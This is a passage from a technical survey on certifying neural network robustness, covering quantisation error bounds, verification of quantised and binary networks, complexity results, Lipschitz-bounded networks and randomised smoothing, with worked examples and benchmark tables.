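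In a deep network, δ depends on how errors pass from layer to layer. Let z be the original network's activations entering a layer, and let e be the amount by which they exceed the quantised network's. If W and Ŵ are the original and quantised weights, the two results of the multiplication differ by

(W − Ŵ)z + Ŵe.

The error in a layer's output is the sum of the new error from quantising the layer's weights and the error already in its input after passing through those weights. Rounding the activations adds an error of up to half a quantisation step, or up to a full step if the hardware discards the fractional part instead of rounding to the nearest value. ReLU never enlarges the difference between the quantised and original values.

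If each layer can double the error it receives and add 0.01 more, the total after six layers can reach 0.63, but it stays below 0.02 if each layer at most halves the incoming error. A network whose layers have small Lipschitz constants therefore tolerates quantisation better, other things being equal.

### Do fewer bits make a network more or less robust?

Rounding an activation, like rounding an input, can remove a small change or enlarge it. Later layers of a deep network may then enlarge the change further. In 2019, Lin and co-workers described this effect in quantised networks and called it *error amplification*.

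Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that robustness doesn't rise or fall steadily with the number of bits. One of their illustrations is 5/16, which rounds to 3/8 with three binary places, 1/4 with two and 1/2 with one (rounding halves up).

Suppose a classifier gives class A the score 10wx, where w = 5/16, and class B the constant score 3. All three formats store 10 and 3 exactly, so only w changes. The table shows the effect on the input x = 1.5, which belongs to class A.

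| Binary places | Stored value of w | Boundary | Distance from 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.3125 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

At radius 0.5, the input is robust for the exact network and for the three-place and one-place versions, but not for the two-place version. A proof of robustness for the exact network would therefore be a false certificate for the two-place version, even though the coarser one-place version is robust. For an input well inside class B, the order is reversed.

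In Giacobbe and colleagues' example, every format stores the weights of the four hidden units exactly. The differences there come entirely from rounding the activations, so choosing weights that fit the format doesn't solve the problem.

They also tested a classifier of handwritten digits with 890 units, quantised to between 6 and 10 bits. They compared an exact analysis of the integer network with two cheaper methods, a verifier for real-valued networks called Reluplex and a gradient attack designed for quantised networks. Both cheaper methods sometimes gave wrong conclusions about the quantised network, and did so more often as the number of bits fell. A verifier for the real-valued network can go wrong in three ways:

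- It proves an input robust, but the quantised network changes its class within the ball.
- It finds a counterexample, but the quantised network is robust.
- Neither network is robust, but the counterexample it finds works only on the real-valued one.

The exact analysis also showed that the digit classifier needed more bits to be acceptably robust than its test accuracy suggested. In a separate test, Giacobbe and colleagues examined a network that predicts students' mathematics grades. They calculated the largest possible difference between the predictions for two students identical except for gender, and found that it grew as the number of bits fell.

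Attacks on more strongly quantised networks give mixed results. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) compared ordinary 32-bit networks with versions quantised to 1–4 bits. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under four attacks.

| Attack | 32 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 47% | 38% | 44% | 39% | 61% |
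| BIM (many small gradient steps) | 34% | 20% | 24% | 27% | 68% |
| CW (seeks a small ℓ2 change) | 32% | 19% | 29% | 20% | 60% |
| SPSA (estimates the gradient from outputs) | 41% | 25% | 43% | 26% | 64% |

The 4-bit network did worse than the 32-bit one under every attack, by 9 to 16 percentage points. The 1-bit network did best, but this probably overstates its robustness. Many small steps (BIM) reduced its accuracy less than one large step (FGSM), which is one of the signs of a hidden gradient described earlier. The same happened on photographs of house numbers, where the 1-bit network was 72% accurate under BIM and 64% under FGSM. SPSA doesn't need the true gradient, but it compares outputs at nearby inputs, so it can also fail where the output is flat.

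These results are good evidence that 4-bit quantisation can make a network easier to attack, but much weaker evidence that 1-bit quantisation protects it. An attack designed for step-shaped functions might considerably lower the robustness measured at 1 bit.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

A proof for the original network carries over to the quantised one if we can bound how much quantisation changes the scores throughout the perturbation ball. Suppose the original network's margin is at least m everywhere in the ball, and quantisation moves each score by at most δ there. If m exceeds 2δ, the quantised network gives every input in the ball the same class. The bound has to cover the whole ball because we can infer little about the error elsewhere from the error at the centre.

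QEBVerif (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2023) calculates such bounds. It tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer, first with quick bounds and then, where necessary, with mixed-integer programming. A "symbolic" version of the quick stage also tracks how the differences depend on the inputs.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses a different kind of bound, the *zonotope*. This is a set of points described by a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own noise term between −1 and 1. Two units that depend on the same input share its noise term, so their errors can cancel, as the x₂ terms did in the linear bounds.

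Multiplying by weights turns one zonotope into another without any loss. Rounding and clipping need an approximation. Suppose a unit's sum lies between −2 and 3, measured in steps of the grid, and the upper clipping limit is well above 3. The unit's output is a staircase that stays at 0 up to x = 0.5 and then climbs to 3. Debbas and colleagues enclose it between two parallel lines,

2x/3 − 1/3 and 2x/3 + 4/3.

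The lines are 1.67 apart vertically, compared with 1.2 for an ordinary ReLU unit on the same range, so rounding makes the approximation looser. Treating rounding and clipping as one operation adds one noise term per unit instead of two. A more accurate version, the constrained zonotope, also rules out impossible outputs, such as negative ones.

The method was tested on ten networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Every test used perturbation balls around the same input point, with activations quantised to 6, 8 or 10 bits. The table shows the average width of the interval proved to contain the quantisation error of a score.

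| ℓ∞ radius | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13/256 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 26/256 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The plain zonotopes took a few milliseconds and the other methods less than a second on average. All the intervals are sound, but they become very wide in larger balls.

Much of that width comes from the method of analysis rather than from quantisation. At radius 19/256, the two zonotope bounds varied by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although 10-bit rounding is far finer. The method analyses the two networks separately and then subtracts the results, which discards information about how similar they are. Even two identical networks would appear to differ. For example, the score of the two-unit ReLU network ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 in the ball of radius 0.3 around (1,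 0). Subtracting this range from itself as though the two scores were unrelated gives −1.2 to 1.2, when the true difference is always zero. QEBVerif avoids this loss by tracking the difference directly, which may explain its advantage in larger balls.

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) also tracks the difference between the two networks, but its guarantee covers most inputs rather than all of them. The method proves that the networks' outputs stay within a chosen tolerance of each other on at least a given share of a perturbation ball's volume, such as 99.99%. An engineer can use this to tell whether large errors are rare or common, whereas a worst-case test fails in both cases, whether the errors affect 0.5% of inputs or 10%.

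SimCert finds two linear functions of the input that bound the difference between the original and quantised networks' outputs from below and above. It then bounds how often each function exceeds the tolerance. Earlier work did this with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the inputs. SimCert applies Bernstein's inequality, which also uses their variance and often gives a tighter bound.

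These probability bounds can be very loose. In the paper's illustration, a single input x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between the lines 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference is within 0.5 for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6%. But the upper line never exceeds 0.43, and the lower line stays above −0.5 whenever x is above −0.556, so the two lines alone guarantee a difference within 0.5 for at least 77.8% of inputs.

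SimCert handles larger networks than those in the zonotope tests. On handwritten digits, with 15 pixels allowed to vary, its certified radius at the 99.99% level was 0.032 for a network with three layers of 1,024 units and 0.017 for one with four. Hoeffding's inequality gave radii of 0.021 and 0.012. These radii concern the similarity of two networks, not the robustness of a class. The largest network, for CIFAR-10, had five layers of 2,048 units, but that test removed units instead of quantising the network. With 10% removed and 30 pixels allowed to vary, giving up the guarantee on 0.01% of the ball increased the radius from 0.299 to 0.350.

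Li and colleagues' equations cover changes to the weights but not the rounding of activations, so their guarantee doesn't directly apply to a network that runs entirely on integers. The guarantee also gives little protection against an attacker, who can search for inputs in the remaining 0.01%.

### Verifying the quantised network directly

A verifier can avoid the comparison by analysing the integer network directly. An 8-bit unit can have up to 256 output levels, so branch and bound can no longer treat it as either on or off. Henzinger and colleagues note that methods based on linear programming become extremely inefficient for this reason.

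*Bit-vector solvers* represent each integer by its bits, and each addition, multiplication and rounding step by the logic the hardware carries out. The solver then searches the ball around an input for a point that the network classifies differently. If it proves that no such point exists, the input is robust within that ball under the network's exact integer arithmetic.

How we write the sums greatly affects the solver's running time. A unit with 1,000 inputs could add its terms one after another, in a chain of 999 additions, or add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, in ten rounds. The total is the same if the format has enough bits for every intermediate result. Giacobbe and colleagues added in pairs, and their solver found every attack on the 890-unit network within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours 41 minutes. With the usual chain, it ran out of time on every case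 above 6 bits.

Henzinger and colleagues later made this approach up to a thousand times faster. They first calculate the range of values each unit can take. They replace a unit that can take only one value with a constant, and give every other unit only as many bits as its range needs. They also remove repeated bit-level calculations.

*Integer programming* describes the network by linear inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Rounding fits this form well. If a unit's sum is a whole number t, dividing it by 4 and rounding down gives the whole number y that satisfies

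4y ≤ t ≤ 4y + 3.

*QVIP* (2022) uses integer programming to verify quantised networks. Like the bit-vector method, it is sound and complete in principle, but Debbas and colleagues say that exact methods of both kinds need a lot of computation and are hard to scale.

Interval bounds are much faster and still sound. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so we can bound their output by applying them to the two ends of a range, as we did with ReLU. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) uses this calculation during training.

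Interval bounds can be exact when the activations are step functions. Consider the two-unit network again, at (1, 0) with ℓ∞ radius 0.3 and b = 1. Both hidden units receive values between 0.4 and 1.6. With ReLU, this gave a score range of −0.2 to 2.2, which includes both signs and so could not certify the input. A step unit returns 1 for every value between 0.4 and 1.6, so the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 throughout the ball. Intervals still ignore the link between the two units, but this doesn't loosen the bound because both outputs are constant. With steps, intervals certify this input at every radius below 0.5, its true distance to the boundary, compared with every radius below 0.25 for ReLU.

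Adding more levels makes the interval bound too loose again. With the four-level staircase from the earlier section, each unit returns between 0.5 and 1.5, so the interval for the score runs from 0 to 2 and no longer proves that class 1 wins. The true minimum is 0.5, because the two units can't both return 0.5 at the same point.

*Binary networks* are the most heavily quantised, with every weight and activation either 1 or −1. A unit counts how many of its inputs match its weights and compares the count with a threshold. For example, the inputs (1, −1, 1) match the weights (1, 1, −1) in one place out of three. If the unit needs two matches to return 1, it returns −1, but flipping the second input makes it return 1. Logic formulas can express these counts, so an ordinary *satisfiability solver*, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, can verify the network.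 Henzinger and colleagues report that this works for networks of a decent size, but that binary networks are uncommon in practice.

Binary networks are simple, but verifying them is NP-hard. In *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore use special hardware to search for counterexamples, which are small changes to the input that change the class. They express the network's calculation and the desired change of class as a single quadratic function of many bits, which is lowest at a counterexample. The hardware flips one bit at a time to lower this function, and random errors in its memory help it escape from poor solutions.

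Even an imperfect solution may contain a working attack, and running the network once can confirm it. Vadlamani and colleagues project that the hardware will converge 178 times faster than an ordinary processor and use power 1,538 times more efficiently. Like any attack, the method can prove only that an input is *not* robust.

### Why a finite problem can still be hard

Verifying a quantised network is decidable because the network has finitely many possible inputs. It can still be difficult, since whole numbers are in some ways harder to work with than real numbers.

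Suppose class A wins when 3a + 5b + 7c is within 1/2 of 11. If a, b and c can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, then A wins at a = 1, b = 1 and c = 3/7, for example. If each must be 0 or 1, the possible totals are 0, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 15, so A never wins. We can list every total for three variables, but no fast method is known for the general problem with many variables and long coefficients. A verifier for real-valued networks can solve each linear case quickly because it can use fractions between 0 and 1.

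Restricting values to a grid can also change the problem being solved. In Wurm's network for logic puzzles, an input of 1/2 makes both "A is true" and "A is false" count as zero, which neither 0 nor 1 can do. Wurm points out that searching for a hidden trigger with continuous values is therefore a different problem from searching with quantised ones, not just a more precise version of it.

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantised network can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it also contains harder problems. Because verifying real-valued networks is NP-complete, the result seemed to show that quantisation itself makes verification harder.

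*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that this reading is wrong, because the extra difficulty requires two further conditions. The property to verify must be able to refer to individual bits, and the number of bits must be part of the problem, written as an ordinary number. The table gives the paper's results for finding an input that satisfies one set of constraints and produces an output that satisfies another.

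| What the verifier receives | Linear conditions | Conditions on bits |
|---|---|---|
| A network already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights and a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights and any floating-point format | NP-complete | at least PSPACE-hard |

The way the bit width is written matters because a few digits can specify a very large format. The number 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but a single activation in a 1,000,000-bit format is a million bits long. A counterexample can therefore be exponentially longer than the problem description, so a program can't rely on writing it down and checking it quickly.

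Henzinger and colleagues' proof uses such formats. It starts from logic puzzles of the form "for every choice of these variables, there is a choice of those variables that makes the formula true". A solution must list the right response to every choice, and with 20 variables to respond to, the list has about a million entries. A million-bit activation can store the list, one entry per bit, and conditions on bits can check all the entries at once.

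For an ordinary 8-bit network, a counterexample is short and can be checked by running the network once, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. The problem is also NP-hard, because a network can represent a logic puzzle using no weights or constants more precise than 1/2. Reducing the precision of the weights therefore doesn't make the worst case easy.

The table's entry for linear conditions and exact weights is less secure than the others, because Alsmann and colleagues' proof assumes that a program can quantise the weights in a reasonable time. If the format has exponentially many bits, even writing out 1/3 takes exponentially long. This doubt doesn't affect formats in common use.

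They conclude that quantised networks can be soundly verified with no asymptotic overhead over real-valued networks. But NP-completeness describes only how running time grows in the worst case, and two NP-complete problems can take very different amounts of time in practice. Bit-vector verification took hours on a network with 890 units, whereas leading verifiers for real-valued networks now settle many problems on networks with over half a million parameters within 30 seconds.

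## Can a classifier be built so that each answer comes with a safe radius?

A classifier can return a certified radius with every answer, without a verifier searching the perturbation ball, if its design limits how quickly its scores change as the input changes. A *Lipschitz-bounded network* has weights that enforce this limit, so a single run gives both the class and the radius. *Randomised smoothing* achieves the limit with any network weights by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Both methods usually measure the radius in ℓ2.

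### Multiplying the layers' constants

An input with margin m is robust at every ε below m/L, so certifying a radius requires an upper bound on L. Computing L exactly is hard for a large network, but it is easy to get an upper bound by bounding each layer separately and multiplying the results. If one layer at most doubles any change and the next at most triples it, the two together multiply it by at most 6.

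Under ℓ2, the Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix W is its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. Adding a bias doesn't change this constant, and ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on L.

In the two-unit ReLU network from earlier sections, the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which stretches every vector by a factor of √2, and the output weights (1, 1) have norm √2. The product of these two factors, 2, is the network's true Lipschitz constant. At (1, 0) the margin is 1, so the certified radius is 1/2, which is the true distance to the boundary.

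The product of the layers' spectral norms usually overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every positive input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant for positive inputs is 1. But each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100 and the certified radius is 100 times too small. The bound is exact only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is seldom true in an ordinary network. The error also compounds with depth. With 20 layers of spectral norm 2, the bound is about a million, and a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.00001.

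The spectral norms also need to be computed carefully, because an underestimate of L can produce false certificates. The usual method, *power iteration*, repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that W stretches most. No vector is stretched by more than the spectral norm, so stopping early gives an underestimate. For a matrix that stretches two perpendicular directions by 3 and 2, starting halfway between them gives estimates of 2.55, then 2.86, rising towards 3. *Gram iteration* works on the whole matrix and approaches the answer from above, with estimates of 3.61 and then 3.14 in this example. Brau and colleagues recommend bounding from above to avoid false certificates.

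### Layers that preserve length

The product bound is exact for a chain of *orthogonal* matrices. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation does, so a chain of them does too, and both the bound and the true constant are 1. The activation function can still shrink changes, so networks with orthogonal matrices often use the sorting activations described earlier instead of ReLU.

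Ordinary training would soon make the matrices non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues divide the remedies into three groups:

- **Penalties.** Cisse and co-workers (2017) added a term to the training loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. This only brings the weights close to orthogonal. If each of 50 layers stretches some vectors by 1% too much, the bound rises to 1.64.
- **Parameterisation.** The computer trains an unrestricted matrix θ and converts it to an orthogonal one, for example by taking the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. With two dimensions, this turns a single number t into a rotation by the angle t. The conversion is exact, but training has to repeat it for every layer at every step.
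- **Restricted updates.** The weights start out orthogonal, and each training step multiplies them by a small rotation, so they stay orthogonal.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used restricted updates to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Exact rotations are slow to compute, so the method approximates small ones with the first few terms of a series. With three terms, a rotation by 0.01 radians in the plane stretches vectors by about one part in a billion. These errors build up, so after each pass through the training data the method replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

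Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels by *convolution*, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Hu and colleagues argue that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it merely shifts the image, possibly reversing the sign. The claim fails for some wide convolutions, such as the weights (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) on a row of three pixels that wraps around at the ends, but it holds when the weights span no more than half the image, as they do in practice. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

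Transformers are harder to adapt. Their central operation, attention, multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Training for a large margin

A small Lipschitz constant is of little use if the margins are also small. Brau and colleagues show how the two interact, using a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network certified a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

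*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) gives a simple way to train for certifiable margins by adding an extra class to the network. The extra class's score is the highest that any rival could reach, relative to the winner, within a distance ε of the input. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3, and the gap between them changes by at most 10 per unit of input. For ε = 0.141, the extra score is 3 + 1.41 = 4.41, which is below 5, so the input is certified. For ε = 0.282, it is 5.82, so the extra class wins and the input is not certified. The extra class is always a wrong answer in training, so the network can reduce its loss by raising the margin or by lowering its Lipschitz constant.

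This method uses one global constant for all inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko had criticised global constants because a few steep regions can determine them. Leino and colleagues proved that a global constant need not be a disadvantage. If a classifier's local constants certify some finite set of points, another classifier gives those points the same classes and certifies them with its global constant. The second classifier's score is the distance to the boundary of the nearest-point rule from the section on training, so the score has the same slope everywhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier, or that it will be accurate on new inputs.

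In their experiments, training made the bounds much tighter. They compared the steepest slope they could find in each trained network with the product bound. The slope reached 83% of the bound on handwritten digits, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. For ordinary networks, the bound was several orders of magnitude larger. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255 was 58%, and Leino and colleagues estimate that a perfectly tight bound would raise it to at most about 64%.

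### What the best Lipschitz-bounded networks reach

The table shows CIFAR-10 results reported by Hu and colleagues. BRONet comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), and AOL, a 2022 design by Prach and Lampert, uses nearly orthogonal layers. The models in the last two rows were trained with extra images from an image generator.

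| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
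| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At similar size, LipNeXt's advantage over BRONet grows from 0.6 percentage points at the lowest radius to 3.4 points at the highest. Extra data matters more than the design. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 8 to 12 points, while enlarging LipNeXt without adding such images lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so further gains of this kind will require increasingly large amounts of data.

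ImageNet is much harder. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, has 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. BRONet, which has only 86 million parameters and was trained with generated images, reaches 40.7% at the same radius. At radius 1, a separately trained LipNeXt has 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters.

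Hu and colleagues say the gains from scale do not level off. Their tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes support this for width but not for depth. At radius 1, making a 32-layer network four times wider raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening another network from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%, slightly below the result at 64 layers.

Still, exact verifiers can't handle networks anywhere near this size. Murray notes that a Lipschitz certificate takes milliseconds per input, because the bound is computed once and each certificate needs only the scores.

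### Taking a vote under noise

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing one, called the *base classifier*. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often when we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. Lecuyer and co-workers first proved that this makes the answer robust. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the largest radius that the method can guarantee.

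Suppose the base classifier returns class A with probability at least p under noise centred on x, where p is above 1/2. To find how far the probability of A can fall when we move the input by δ, we have to consider every region of inputs that the base classifier could assign to A, because we know nothing else about it.

The worst region contains points that are likely under noise centred on x but unlikely under noise centred on x + δ. At a point z, the second probability density divided by the first is

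exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst region therefore consists of all points up to some cut-off in that direction. It is a *half-space*, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

For the half-space to have probability p, its boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the same normal distribution function as before. Moving the input by δ brings it closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the probability of A falls to

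Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Class A then still wins the vote, so **the smoothed classifier is robust at every ℓ2 radius below σΦ⁻¹(p)**.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. With the same noise, the radius is 0.13 for p = 0.6, 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.55 for p = 0.999.

The same formula gave the distance to a flat boundary from the error rate under noise, but that estimate was unreliable when the boundary was curved. The radius guaranteed by smoothing holds for curved boundaries too, because a flat boundary is the worst case. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still misclassify an input right next to x, but a small region of such errors has almost no effect on the vote.

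If no class has a probability above 1/2, a more general formula can still give a radius. When the top class has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, the radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, the radius is 0.18. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing also bounds a Lipschitz constant. If we use Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability as its score, each score changes by at most 1/σ per unit change in the input, and the gap between two scores changes by at most 2/σ. Dividing the margin by 2/σ gives the formula above.

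### Any base classifier will do

The proof makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so it covers transformers, step activations and networks with quantised weights or activations. In the step network from the section on activations, class 1 is the cone where x₁ > |x₂|. At (2, 0), both hidden units return 1 with probability 0.995 under noise with σ = 0.5, so smoothing certifies a radius of 1.30. The true distance from this input to the smoothed classifier's boundary is about 1.41. When we replaced the steps with ramps of width 0.1, dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gave a radius of 0.025.

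Rounding the noisy input to a grid doesn't invalidate the certificate either, because we can count the rounding as part of the base classifier. But Gaussian noise normally requires floating-point arithmetic, which some low-power hardware lacks. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) therefore uses a discrete version of Gaussian noise and only integer operations. Its certificates cover whole-number changes to the input. According to *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), this method can certify only whole-number radii, which is a significant restriction.

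A certificate is useful only if the base classifier is accurate in heavy noise. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while certified radii are around 1. Networks trained on clean images are inaccurate at this noise level, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

Another option is to remove the noise before classifying the image. The proof still applies because the noise remover and an ordinary classifier together count as the base classifier. *Diffusion models*, the image generators trained to turn noise into pictures step by step, are well suited to this. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that they had produced the best smoothing results, but that errors in their noise estimates leave the classifier with slightly unusual pictures. The paper trains the classifier to tolerate these errors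 and claims new records on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### How many samples does a certificate need?

We can't calculate p exactly for a neural network, so we estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class. They then run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often it predicts that class. From this count they calculate a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is usually 0.001. If the bound is above 1/2, they use it as p in the formula for the radius. Otherwise the method abstains. The new copies are necessary because a class picked for being the most common in one sample will tend to look more likely in that sample than it really is.

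If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get class A, the lower bound on p is about 0.989. For σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.15, close to the 1.16 for p = 0.99.

The number of samples also limits the radius, even if every copy gets the same class. The probability of n identical results is pⁿ, so the lower bound on p is the value for which pⁿ = α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

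and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.81. No input can therefore get a radius above 3.81σ, which is 1.91 for σ = 0.5. With a million samples, the limit rises only to 4.35σ. A classifier that gives every input the same class is robust at every radius, but sampling can't prove it.

Larger radii therefore require a larger σ, which lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' classifiers correctly labeled 67% of unaltered ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

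Sampling is also slow. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certifying an image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that tens or hundreds of thousands of samples are still typical. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer samples. With 100 samples, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the method abstained on 12% of images, which fell to 1% with 10,000 samples.

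### Why smoothing works poorly under ℓ∞

An ℓ2 ball of radius R contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d, where d is the number of input values. For R = 1.16, the ℓ∞ radius is 5.4/255 on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.76/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image, which is less than one step of the 8-bit grid. Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian smoothing can't guarantee anything outside the ℓ2 ball without more information about the base classifier, so a better proof from the same probabilities can't enlarge the ℓ∞ radius.

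In 2020, three groups, led by Greg Yang, Avrim Blum and Aounon Kumar, studied whether other kinds of noise would do better, and found that for broad families of noise, the ℓ∞ radius still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d unless the noise gets stronger. To certify the common radius of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image with Gaussian noise and p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 5.2, or five times the difference between black and white. Hardly any of the picture would remain visible.

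Cohen and colleagues had partly answered this kind of concern by arguing that larger images can tolerate more noise. If we shrink a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, the standard deviation of the noise falls to a quarter. The larger image can therefore take four times as much noise and remain equally recognisable. The ℓ2 radius then grows fourfold, which offsets the growth in √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. But this works only if the extra pixels repeat information that the smaller image already contains.

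Lipschitz-bounded networks designed for ℓ2 have a similar weakness. BRONet was only 21.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Interval training, which targets ℓ∞, gives a *certified* accuracy of about 35% at that radius. Leino and colleagues found that multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a loose bound under ℓ∞, so good ℓ∞ results need a different design, such as SortNet in the earlier table.

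### Which construction certifies more?

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more images than Lipschitz-bounded networks do, even when we compare smoothing results from 2019 with Lipschitz results from 2026.

| Method | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt (2026) | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
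| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 (2019) | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 (2019) | 2 | 57% | 19% |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 (2019) | 3 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, smoothing leads by almost 15 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 images, so their figure is uncertain by about 4 points either way, which is much less than the gap. Smoothing also leads at radius 36/255, because an image certified at 0.5 is certified at every smaller radius. Later work with diffusion models has improved on the 2019 results, so the current gap is probably wider than the table shows.

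On CIFAR-10, the two approaches have been closer. In 2021, Leino and colleagues compared them at radius 36/255 using the same small architecture, and smoothing certified 64.2% of images while their own method certified 58.4%. On handwritten digits at radius 1.58, their method did slightly better than smoothing. Lipschitz-bounded networks have since reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, but with a much larger network and generated training images, so we can't infer which approach would certify more images with equal resources.

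Smoothing probably does better on ImageNet because it doesn't restrict the base classifier. Orthogonal layers rule out most of the functions an ordinary network could learn, and the BRONet paper attributes the small margins of Lipschitz-bounded networks to their limited capacity.

Smoothing requires a lot of computation. Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in less than half a second with a Lipschitz-bounded network, while smoothing took over ten hours. A camera that needs a radius for every frame could use a Lipschitz-bounded network, but smoothing would be too slow because it could require 100,000 samples per frame.

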